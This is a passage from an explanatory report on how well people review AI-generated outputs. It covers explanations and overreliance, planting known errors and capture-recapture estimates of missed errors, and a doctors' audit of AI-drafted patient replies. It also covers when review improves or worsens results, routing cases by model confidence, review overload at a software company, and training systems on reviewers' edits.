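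Explanations can also expose an error. One response said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People rejected 30% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 17% when it was consistent. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so part of this difference may come from the questions themselves. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) argues that explanations need not increase overreliance. The Brazil example suggests one condition for this, that the reader can check the explanation more easily than the original question.

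Showing reviewers the model's verdict may do as much harm as showing them its reasoning. In the fact-checking experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people relied too heavily on the model when they saw its verdict with its confidence, or with its evidence and reasoning. The researchers found no sign of this when people saw only the evidence or search results. The analysis covered claims on which the model had low confidence, where a reviewer's independent judgment matters most. For a similar set of difficult questions, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that showing people the model's top two answers raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. The 5.3-point gain when it was wrong was not significant.

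### Getting reviewers to use sources

A source can settle a question only if the reviewer opens it. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When the AI was wrong and sources were available, people who opened at least one answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who opened none. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so this difference doesn't measure the effect of reading the source.

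Among those who clicked, 63% still gave the wrong answer, although the sources were real and generally accurate. A link to a long web page leaves the reader to find the relevant sentence, so a link to the exact passage should help more. Participants also said that the mere presence of links made answers more credible, which is a problem when the links are poor. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI search tools made claims that their sources did not support and ChatGPT invented sources.

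The source also has to contain the evidence the reviewer needs. In the emissions experiment, participants could find a typing error by checking the table on the screen, but the table didn't show which accounting method was acceptable. An organiser who knows which errors reviewers tend to miss can supply the relevant rule or reference for those cases.

### What a test can settle

Reviewers can test outputs other than code, for example by adding up the rows of a table to check a total or by putting a solution back into its equation. If a test fails, the output or the test itself is wrong. Passing a test rules out only the errors that it would have revealed.

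Suppose 100 of 1,000 programs are wrong, and 70 of these fail the tests while every correct program passes. Of the 930 programs that pass, 30 are wrong, so a pass lowers the chance of an error from 10% to 3.2%. Suppose instead that the model that wrote the programs also wrote the tests, and often misread the request the same way both times. If only 20 of the wrong programs fail these tests, 80 of the 980 that pass are wrong, or 8.2%. The reviewer would then know little more than before, but might feel much safer. Before relying on a test, a reviewer should check that it reflects the original request and covers the cases that matter.

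None of these experiments compared reviewers who could run tests with reviewers who couldn't. The contractors in McAleese and colleagues' main experiment could run the code they reviewed, but still missed many bugs that the critics caught. OpenAI found that running code and having access to the whole codebase improve review, but that finding is about a model reviewer, not human reviewers.

A critic could supply a test with each critique. A programmer who doubts the warning about "/safedir" could then run the program on "/safedir-old/notes.txt" instead of judging the critic's argument. This should make invented bugs easier to dismiss. But a tool that posted only critiques with a failing test would leave out faults that no test can demonstrate, such as misleading emphasis in a summary.

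## Measuring what reviewers miss

A correction log lists only the errors that reviewers caught. As with the software students' journals, a low correction rate can therefore mean either that the outputs were good or that the review was poor.

Software teams faced this problem long before AI drafts, when several people inspected a document or program for defects. Briand, El Emam and colleagues, in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, describe two rules based on defect counts. One compares the number found with the historical average, so a team may reinspect a good document because it contained few defects, and pass a bad one because the inspectors were careless. The other sets upper and lower limits for a document of a given size, so inspectors may stop once they have found enough defects to satisfy the rule.

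According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, researchers who study AI-drafted replies to patients commonly measure message length and edit distance (how much of the text the clinician changed). Neither measure shows whether the clinician changed the parts that were wrong.

### Planting known errors

One way to measure misses is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers find. Radar surveillance systems did this by showing artificial aircraft, which kept operators alert and measured their performance. Harlan Mills applied the idea to software testing in the early 1970s. The experiments in *QE4PE* and *EduPanel* used planted errors to study marks and ratings, but an organisation can also use them to estimate how many natural errors its own reviewers miss:

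1. Collect real failures from complaints, incident reports and late corrections, and sort them by type. Include omissions, which are especially hard to spot in clinical notes, according to *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted medical records.
2. Take outputs that an expert has already checked and found right, and put one error into each. Keep the original and a record of the change.
3. Mix the altered outputs into ordinary work in random order, at a rate that keeps errors about as rare as usual.
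4. Score each planted error as caught, missed, or noticed but badly repaired. Score some unaltered outputs as well, to get a false alarm rate.
5. Restore the original text of every altered output before anything leaves the building, whether or not the reviewer caught the error.

Suppose a team plants 20 errors among 2,000 outputs, and its reviewers catch 16 of them. The detection rate is 80%. If the reviewers also found 40 errors that the team hadn't planted, there were probably about 50 such errors in total (40 / 0.8), and the reviewers missed about 10.

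That estimate is very uncertain because it relies on only 20 planted errors. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 58% to 92%, so reviewers could have missed anywhere from about 3 to 29 errors. The table shows how the range narrows when reviewers catch 80% of a larger set of planted errors.

| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval for the detection rate | Natural errors missed, if reviewers found 40 |
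|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% | 3 to 29 |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% | 6 to 16 |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% | 7 to 14 |

At one planted error per 100 outputs, a test with 100 planted errors takes 10,000 outputs. A team can finish sooner by planting errors more densely, but reviewers may catch a larger share of errors when they see them more often than usual.

The overall rate also depends on which errors the team planted. Suppose the 20 planted errors were 10 misspelled names and 10 wrong doses, and the reviewers caught all the names but only 6 of the doses. If the 40 natural errors they found were 10 names and 30 doses, the estimated number of natural dose errors is 30 / 0.6, or 50. The reviewers then missed about 20 errors, twice the 10 estimated from the overall rate.

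The choice of which errors to count can change a study's conclusion. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) compares a five-stage review with a single fresh review on 423 planted design defects. The five-stage review found 45% of them and the single review found 50%, which counted as equivalent under the study's 15-point margin. When the analysis covered only omitted decisions and defects visible in the document, the adjusted gap grew from 7.8 to 11.2 points, and the two reviews no longer counted as equivalent.

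Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. Briand and colleagues cite this objection from a 1987 book on software reliability by Musa and two co-authors, who argued that it is hard to plant defects like those that occur naturally. If reviewers find 40 natural errors and catch 80% of the planted ones, the estimate is that there were 50 natural errors and they missed 10. But if they catch only 50% of natural errors, there were 80 and they missed 40.

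Reusing the system's own past mistakes avoids some of this artificiality, but the team has to choose them carefully. Mistakes that reviewers caught the first time are probably easier to spot than average, and those that surfaced only through complaints are probably harder, so a test made only from complaints would make the reviewers look worse than they are.

### Comparing two reviewers

A team can also estimate missed errors without planting any, by having two people review the same outputs separately. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They mark and release some animals, then later catch a second group. If most of the second group already have marks, the population must be small. In review, the errors the first person finds correspond to the marked animals. Briand and colleagues trace this use of two testers to a 1973 report by Basin.

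With *n*₁ and *n*₂ for the number of errors each reviewer finds and *m* for the number they both find, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose one reviewer finds 30 errors and a second finds 24, with 18 in common. The second reviewer found 18 of the first one's 30 errors, or 60%. If the second reviewer also found 60% of all the errors, the total is 24 / 0.6, or 40, which is what the formula gives. Together the reviewers found 30 + 24 − 18, or 36, so about 4 remain.

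Small changes in the overlap change the estimate considerably. With 16 errors in common instead of 18, the estimated total is 45 and about 7 remain undetected, while with 20 in common, the total is 36 and about 2 remain.

The team needs a record of which errors each person found alone and which both found. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) makes the same point about factory-style inspection, and develops other estimates for cases where nobody kept one. The team also has to remove false alarms before estimating the total. If 6 of the first reviewer's 30 findings were not errors, and the second reviewer flagged none of those 6, the corrected estimate is 24 × 24 / 18, or 32 errors, of which about 2 remain undetected.

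The most serious problem is that some errors are hard for everyone to find. Suppose the outputs contain another 20 errors that neither reviewer has the knowledge to recognise. The reviewers still find 30 and 24, with 18 in common, so the estimate is still 40. But the true total is now 60, and 24 errors remain undetected instead of 4. A milder underestimate occurs whenever some errors are harder than others, because both reviewers tend to find the easy ones, which increases their overlap and makes them look more thorough than they are.

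Briand and colleagues tested how large this problem is in practice. Software professionals at NASA had inspected eight requirements documents, which describe what a program should do. The documents contained known defects that had been introduced while people wrote them. The researchers combined the inspectors' findings into groups of different sizes and compared each estimate with the known number of defects.

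The estimates were usually too low. No method was accurate enough to rely on with fewer than four inspectors. With three, one of the better methods had a median error of more than 27%. With four or five, the methods that allowed some defects to be harder to find than others had median errors between 5% and 16%.

For four inspectors, Briand and colleagues recommend a method called the jackknife, which relies on the errors that only one person found. Many such errors suggest that there are others nobody found. In its simplest form, with *k* reviewers, the estimate is

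*N* = errors found by anyone + (*k* − 1) / *k* × errors found by exactly one reviewer

If four reviewers find 36 errors between them, and 12 of these were each found by only one reviewer, the estimated total is 36 + ¾ × 12, or 45. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* reports that most evaluations recommend this approach, but that the field lacks practical experience with it. The same family of estimates can handle larger groups. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes a tool that treats each batch of reports from crowd testers as a new capture and predicts the total number of bugs.

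Two reviewers may still be enough for the simpler decision of whether to inspect again. El Emam and Laitenberger (2001), in *Evaluating capture-recapture models with two inspectors*, simulated code inspections and found that a model allowing for inspectors of different ability worked well when its assumptions held. Using the model also led to better decisions than never reinspecting. But a simulation that meets the assumptions can't show how often real reviewers break them. For AI outputs, a sensible compromise is to have four people separately review a small sample and to treat the resulting estimate as a minimum.

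### Agreement is not accuracy

Reviewers who start from the same AI draft tend to miss the same errors. Suppose a draft contains 50 errors, and its fluent wording leads both reviewers to accept the same 30. Both find the other 20. The two-reviewer estimate of the total is 20 × 20 / 20, or 20, which implies that no errors remain. The reviewers also agree on every decision, which many organisations would take as a sign of quality.

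Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much a shared suggestion can raise agreement. They recruited 410 people online to label excerpts from community conversations. In the main experiment, five people labeled each of 200 excerpts about health and vaccine decisions in New York, choosing from a list of 20 labels. Some worked without help. Others saw GPT-4's suggested labels as text, with or without a note that they came from an AI, or saw them already highlighted.

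| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| GPT-4's average score against the majority's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The last row uses F1, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 for a perfect match. Its right-hand figure comes from the group that saw the suggestions as plain text. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so the model appeared to perform much better only because the people whose labels served as the answer key had seen its suggestions. Conclusions drawn from the labels also changed. The majority found 4 excerpts in which people based vaccine decisions on data when working without help, compared with 19 when given text suggestions.

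Since the task was a matter of interpretation, the suggestions might have helped people notice things they had overlooked. An earlier experiment on grammar gives clearer evidence that the extra agreement can come with lower quality. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) had five trained students label the grammar of 360 sentences. For each sentence, one student wrote labels from scratch and a second corrected them, while two others each corrected the output of a different parser, a program that analyses grammar. The correctors did not know where the labels came from.

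One of the programs, Turbo, matched 82.3% of the labels people made from scratch and 89.2% of those people made by correcting its output. Where the two versions disagreed, the remaining student judged them without knowing how each label was made, and preferred the one made from scratch in 62% to 64% of cases. So a team that tested Turbo against its own corrected output would have overrated the program and used a worse answer key.

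Drafts from a different system don't fully solve this. The Turbo parser also matched 84.4% of the labels people made by correcting the other parser's output, about 2 points more than it scored against labels people made from scratch. For a fair measure of accuracy, someone has to produce the answers for a sample of cases without seeing any system's output.

### An audit of replies to patients

Biro and colleagues audited doctors in this way in a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. Many American health systems now use AI to draft replies to patients' online portal messages, and a doctor is supposed to check each draft before sending it. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the researchers recruited 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area. In a simulation, each doctor received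 18 patient messages with AI-generated replies, which they could edit before "sending".

Four of the 18 drafts contained a known error. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes them:

- a typing error in the name of a medicine
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

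The researchers counted an error as missed if the doctor sent the reply without adequately dealing with it. According to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates, each of the four errors was missed by 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors. On average, doctors missed errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts. Only one doctor adequately dealt with all four errors.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors (seven to nine people) sent each faulty draft unedited. Since 13 to 15 missed each error, another four to eight must have edited the draft but left the error in. Someone who checked only whether doctors edited the draft would have counted those four to eight as careful reviewers.

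After the task, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% said the drafts were safe to use. A clinic relying on a satisfaction survey would probably have concluded that its review process was working.

As an illustration, if these detection rates applied to a clinic where 2% of drafts are faulty, about 13 of every 1,000 replies doctors sent would contain an error. But the study's 80 decisions about faulty drafts concerned just four errors, and another four might have given quite different results. Medical review can also work much better than this. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

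Errors were also common in the simulation, appearing in 4 of the 18 drafts. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, they might miss more in a clinic where faulty drafts are rarer, although concern for a real patient's safety could make them more careful. All the doctors worked from drafts, so the results don't show how many would have recognised the blood clot without one. A clinic repeating the audit could give some doctors the same messages with no draft. It should also count unnecessary or harmful changes to the correct drafts, because a doctor who rewrites everything might catch more errors but save no time.

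### Errors nobody thought to plant

A team can plant only the kinds of error it knows about. If a new version of the system starts to invent references, a test built from misspellings and wrong totals will give the same score as before, even if reviewers miss the invented references. The two-reviewer method can reveal a new kind of error only if at least one reviewer recognises it.

The team can look for unfamiliar errors by having a specialist recheck a random sample of the outputs that reviewers accepted, with the source documents and more time. This takes a lot of work when errors are rare. If the specialist checks 300 accepted outputs and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 20 missed errors in 2,000 outputs. When the specialist finds a new kind of error, the team can add it to the set of errors it plants.

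Reviewers may also behave differently when they know about the test. They may read more carefully for a week, or learn to recognise the planted errors by their odd wording and look only for those. Planting a few errors throughout the year reduces the first problem, because the test then covers ordinary working days. The team can tell reviewers about the planted errors without saying when they will appear, which is also fairer than testing them in secret.

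The number of natural errors that reviewers find can show whether an announced test has changed their behaviour. Suppose they usually find 100 natural errors in every 5,000 outputs, but find 150 in 5,000 similar outputs when they know they are being tested. If they catch 80% of the planted errors during the test, their usual detection rate is probably closer to two thirds of that, or 53%.

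## Deciding when human review is worth having

Reviewers correct some wrong outputs and spoil some right ones, so review improves the results only if the corrections are worth more than the damage. As a system improves, reviewers have fewer errors to correct and more right outputs to spoil. Review that helped with last year's system can therefore make this year's results worse, even if the reviewers work as they did before.

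### The condition for useful review

Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong before review, *p* the chance that the reviewer successfully repairs a wrong output, and *q* the chance that the reviewer spoils a right one. If a repair is worth *V* and a spoiled output costs *L*, review improves the results when

*e* × *p* × *V* > (1 − *e*) × *q* × *L*, which is the same as *e* > *qL* / (*pV* + *qL*)

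Suppose a reviewer corrects 50% of wrong outputs but introduces errors into 5% of right ones, and both kinds of error do equal harm. Review then lowers accuracy if the AI's error rate is below 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%.

| Per 1,000 outputs: wrong before review | Repaired | Spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| 100 | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| 50 | 25 | 47.5 | 72.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 49.5 | 54.5 |

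In the last row, review leaves more than five times as many wrong outputs as there were before. But if a missed error does ten times as much harm as a spoiled output, the limit falls to 0.05 / 5.05, or about 1%. A hospital and a marketing department could use the same system, with equally good reviewers, and reach opposite decisions about review.

This limit concerns the quality of the results, unlike the earlier break-even error rate for editing, which concerned time. We can include the reviewer's time by adding it to the right-hand side of the condition. If a missed error leads to 600 minutes of later work, a spoiled output leads to 60 minutes, and each review takes 3 minutes, the limit rises from 1% to 2%.

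The chance of spoiling a right output is usually lower than the false alarm rate, because not every false alarm leads to a change. This chance strongly affects the limit, as the next table shows. In the third row, the repair rate is the share of errors in the more idiomatic draft that translation students properly fixed in Scourneau and De Faria Pires's experiment. The 5% spoiling rate in that row is an assumption.

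| Wrong outputs repaired | Right outputs spoiled | Limit, equal stakes | Limit, missed errors cost ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 80% | 5% | 5.9% | 0.6% |
| 16% | 5% | 24% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 1% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

With equal stakes, cutting the spoiling rate from 5% to 1% lowers the limit more than raising the repair rate from 50% to 80%. An organisation can reduce spoiling by having a second person check only the outputs that the first reviewer changed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and the first reviewer repairs 50% of those but spoils 5% of the correct ones. If the second person restores 80% of the spoiled outputs but undoes 10% of the repairs, the number of wrong outputs after review falls from 72.5 to 37, and the second person reads only about 73 outputs. Where the law requires human review, an organisation can't drop it when the error rate falls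 below the limit, but it can still reduce spoiling this way.

### When the model does better alone

Reports and memos are rarely just right or wrong, so the value of human review depends on whether people raise or lower the quality of what the system would have produced alone. Merali measured this in the 2025 paper *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, most of them recruited online. Each worked alone or with one of 13 language models, chosen at random. The tasks, such as revising a financial report or evaluating vendor contracts, took 26 minutes on average. Experienced professionals graded the work out of 7, and a grade of 5 or more doubled the participant's pay from $15 to $30.

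Merali also had models do some of the tasks alone. The comparison covers only tasks that required analysis and writing but no outside tools.

| Who did the work | Average grade |
|---|---|
| People alone | 3.5 |
| People with a model | 4.3 |
| Weaker models alone | about 3.3 to 3.7 |
| Strongest models alone | about 5 to 6 |

Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training raised the grade of the models' unaided work by 0.51 points. The work of people who used the models was graded near 4.3, whichever model they had. People who used a weaker model did better than both unaided people and the model alone. Those who used the strongest models did better than unaided people but worse than the model alone. Merali concludes that people improve weak outputs and lower the quality of strong ones towards their own level.

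Readers have questioned how flat the results with a person were. Each point in Merali's plot is one model's average, so there are few points, and they scatter widely. One reader fitted a line by eye and estimated a rise of about 0.3 points per tenfold increase in compute, whereas Merali's regression gives almost none. Merali replied that the regression gives more weight to models with more submissions and adjusts for some models getting harder tasks by chance. Another reader pointed out that the flat line seems to depend on one very high point and one very low one. The points also lack error bars, which makes it hard to tell a real ceiling from a lack of data. A rise of 0.3 would still be smaller than the 0.51 for models alone, so people would lose part of the gain from better models, but there would be no ceiling at 4.3.

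The experiment also doesn't show why people did worse than the strongest models, as Merali acknowledges. Participants used a chatbot as they liked, rather than reviewing a finished answer from the model. Some may have asked for help with only part of the task, and so never had a draft that would have earned a 6. The paper suggests that people settle for a fixed standard of quality, but their average grade was below the one that would have doubled their pay, so they had good reason to aim higher. The human graders may also have overlooked errors in the models' fluent writing.

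Merali notes that the study may understate what AI can do because participants had only a text chatbot with limited access to tools. The results therefore provide little evidence about systems that can search files, run programs and check their own work. A team can compare unedited and reviewed outputs from its own system by mixing them and having experts grade them without knowing which is which.

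### What other experiments find

Merali's results resemble those of many earlier experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined over 300 results from more than 100 studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combinations did better than either alone when the person was the stronger partner, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. They also did worse than the better partner alone when the task was to make decisions. They did significantly better on tasks that involved creating content than on decisions.

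Most of that research predates generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the first one. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52) than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

If a person has to do the work anyway, the relevant figure is 0.53, which favours using AI. An organisation that could use the AI's output without review needs the second comparison, but only 171 of the 1,955 results in the newer analysis come with a measurement of the AI working alone. Without that measurement, an experiment can't show whether the people were needed.

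Neither average predicts what will happen in a particular workplace, because results vary greatly between experiments. Many of the experiments studied advice or joint writing rather than the review of a finished output. Comparing a combination with the better of two measured scores also puts the combination at a slight disadvantage, because when the two scores are close, the higher one is partly luck. In the newer analysis, AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

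Human-AI combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as something to test in future experiments, because the studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

### Why radiologists did not gain from a good AI

Agarwal and colleagues found that an AI's predictions did not improve the decisions of 227 professional radiologists on average, even though the AI was better than most of them. The radiologists estimated the chance of various abnormalities from chest X-rays, with or without the AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. Because many of these conditions have no definitive test, the researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the averaged opinion of five chest specialists.

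By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's but made them no more accurate on average. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their errors by 4%, so the radiologists had useful information of their own. An ideal combination of their judgment and the AI's would have been more accurate than 86% of them.

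Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Confident predictions that an abnormality was absent helped, while uncertain predictions did harm. In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes, which they estimated from cases that the same radiologist read both with and without AI.

One mistake was giving the AI too little weight. In the model that best fitted the data, radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own a weight of 0.88, where 1 is full weight. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and independent evidence from the AI should multiply those odds by four. The estimate should rise to 50%. With a weight of 0.26, the odds rise by a factor of only 4^0.26, or 1.4, and the estimate reaches 26%. (This ignores the slight underweighting of the radiologist's own evidence.) Underweighting wastes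 information, but it can't explain the harm, because moving an estimate partway toward the correct value still improves it.

The harm came from radiologists treating the AI's prediction as independent of what they had already seen, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose 20% of patients have an abnormality and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance. By itself, that is a mild warning. But if the radiologist has noticed a clear shadow, and the AI usually gives images with such a shadow 70%, then 30% is reassuring. A radiologist who treats it as separate evidence becomes more suspicious when they should become less so. By the researchers' estimates, this mistake would shift the radiologist's judgment in the wrong direction in 22.5% of the assessments, and these became less accurate when radiologists saw the AI's prediction.

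Agarwal and colleagues then used the AI's prediction for each case to calculate whether the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with AI should decide it. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 and varied the cost of missing an abnormality. For one common finding, cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. Even when a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should handle only about half of the cases, and most of those without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, working with AI would be the best choice far more often.

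These results apply to one AI, which used only the image, and to radiologists who had just a short introduction to it. About half of the radiologists did improve with its predictions. The specialists' opinion can also be wrong, so the calculation isn't a safe basis for removing radiologists from real cases. The researchers leave open whether better training would correct the mistakes and whether the findings extend to generative AI.

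### Sending each case to a person or the machine

The condition for useful review can apply to groups of outputs as well as to a whole batch. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and the 100 outputs with the system's lowest confidence scores contain 30 of the errors. The other 900 contain 20, an error rate of 2.2%. The original reviewer, who repairs 50% of wrong outputs and spoils 5% of right ones, would produce the following results.

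| What the reviewer checks | Wrong outputs at the end |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 |
| All 1,000 outputs | 72.5 |
| Only the 100 doubtful ones | 38.5 |

Reviewing a tenth of the 1,000 outputs helps, but reviewing all of them does harm. If a missed error is ten times as harmful as a spoiled output, however, review is worthwhile wherever the error rate exceeds 1%, so the other 900 outputs need review too.

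*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested such a policy on fact-checking. Online participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and could search the web. GPT-4o, without web access, estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers calibrated these estimates.

In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's probability for every statement. The researchers could then compare the participants' accuracy at each probability with the accuracy of simply following the AI.

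| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy of following the AI | Accuracy of people who saw the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better when the AI was unsure and worse when it was confident, so the best policy was to let the AI decide when its probability was below 33% or above 69% and leave the other cases to people. In the second stage, about 2,000 new participants tried this policy and several others. The figure for the AI alone comes from the first stage.

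| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without AI | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without AI | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with the AI's probability | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements between people and the AI worked better than using either alone. Showing people the AI's probability for the statements they received added 0.2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This makes sense because a probability near 50% gives a person very little information. If an organisation wants people to make every decision, showing them the probability adds 3.4 points.

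As in the radiology experiment, people adjusted their judgments too little towards the AI's assessment. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky attribute this mainly to participants' overconfidence in their own information, whereas the radiologists gave too little weight to the AI's information. In the first stage, 16% of the statements that participants called definitely true were false. If overconfidence is the cause, showing reviewers their own error rates may help more than telling them how accurate the AI is.

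With a better model, a smaller share of cases is worth giving to people. The researchers estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o, the best policy would still send a substantial though much smaller share of statements to people. But that policy would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. They did not test the newer model with participants, and instead assumed that people would respond to a given probability as before, even if the statements the new model was unsure about were harder.

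Routing by confidence also keeps reviewers from seeing errors that the system makes confidently. If the scores become unreliable on a new kind of document, wrong outputs will go through unreviewed. The organisation therefore needs to keep checking a random sample of the outputs that skip review, and adjust the scores when they no longer match the results.

### When there is more output than people can review

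Sometimes the volume of output limits how much people can review before anyone has decided how much review is worthwhile. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached about twice its earlier output in the tenth month. By then, it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

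The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet the share of pull requests that the company merged stayed flat, as did the share it later undid. A manager who looked only at these two rates might conclude that review was working as well as before.

The merge rate is weak evidence because reviewers help decide what gets merged. If they start approving code they haven't read properly, the rate stays level or rises. Reverts depend less on the reviewer's opinion, but they reveal only problems that someone noticed and fixed by undoing the change. The number of reverts also depends on how researchers define one. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026), a separate study, counts a change as reverted if a later pull request within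 30 days refers to it and has "revert" in its title. This definition leaves out faults that surface after two months, security holes that nobody has found, and bugs that a programmer fixes with new code.

In the following invented example, the revert rate stays at 1% while review gets much worse.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes merged | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Faulty changes among them | 20 (2%) | 80 (4%) |
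| Share of faulty changes reverted within 30 days | 50% | 25% |
| Reverts | 10 (1%) | 20 (1%) |
| Faulty changes left in the program | 10 | 60 |

People could catch a smaller share of faults in time if they are busier or understand the code less well. But a flat revert rate could equally have a good explanation, such as automated review catching the errors that tired reviewers missed. He and colleagues also found no rise in fixes after merging, which counts slightly against the worst case, but a fix also requires someone to notice the fault. To distinguish these possibilities, the company would have to estimate its missed errors directly, for example by planting errors and measuring how many get caught.

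The number of comments reviewers leave is another imperfect sign of how closely they read, because good code needs few comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counts the comments that human reviewers attach to particular lines of merged code. In early 2024, reviewers left about four comments per thousand lines of code not written with AI, and the rate has since declined.

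Some software projects choose which AI-written changes to review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that merging without any review is uncommon overall. But in projects that do it, 69% of AI-written changes to tests were merged unreviewed, compared with 41% of changes that reorganised existing code and 25% of bug fixes. For changes written by people, the rates ranged only from 8% to 14%. The researchers think this suggests that projects skip review where they believe the risk is low. Skipping review of tests may be unwise, because a faulty test can let errors through in every later change that relies on it.

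Whether to review fewer outputs carefully or all of them quickly depends on how well the team can pick out the risky ones. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of faults when spending 15 minutes per output, but only 40% in half that time. If the volume doubles, the reviewer can skim everything and catch 40 of every 100 faults, or read half of the outputs carefully. A random half would contain about 50 of those faults, of which the reviewer would catch about 30. If the chosen half contained 80, the reviewer would catch 48. Careful review of half therefore catches more only if that half contains more than two thirds (40/60) of the faults.

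## Using corrections and approvals as training data

Developers can use reviewers' decisions to train the next version of a system. This is cheaper than paying people to write training examples, but the new version can learn errors that reviewers miss.

### Three ways to learn from a review

Suppose a system drafts a reply telling a patient to take 50 mg of a medicine, and the reviewer changes this to 5 mg. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to train on such an edit. The developer can train the system to imitate the corrected reply, train it to prefer the corrected reply to the original, or use the size of the edit as a penalty that the system learns to reduce. An "approve" button provides a cruder score, with a reward for approval and nothing for rejection.

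| Training signal | Assumption about the reviewer | What happens to a missed error |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected output as an example | The corrected version is good enough to copy | The system learns to imitate it |
| Preference pair | The corrected version is better than the original | It appears in both versions, so the pair reveals little about it |
| Editing or approval as a score | Worse outputs get more edits or fewer approvals | The output scores better than it should |

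A reviewer who changes "cat" to "dog" in O'Brien's example creates a misleading preference pair. In the asthma transcript, restoring "no history" changes one word, so a dangerous error gets a very small penalty. A draft that the user leaves alone gets no penalty, even if it is full of errors. Misra and colleagues expect edits to be reasonably good because users need the text for their own purposes. Needing the text gives users a reason to fix the errors they notice but doesn't help them find the others.

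In theory, imitation should work best when edits bring a draft close to the user's ideal, while preference pairs can also make use of partial improvements. Misra and colleagues tested this on summaries and emails, using a language model to play a user with hidden style preferences, such as brevity or bullet points. A thorough version of this user edited each training draft to meet all the preferences, and a less thorough version edited it to meet only some. The table shows how much editing the thorough user still had to do after training, measured as word changes divided by draft length.

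| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Corrected drafts as examples | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
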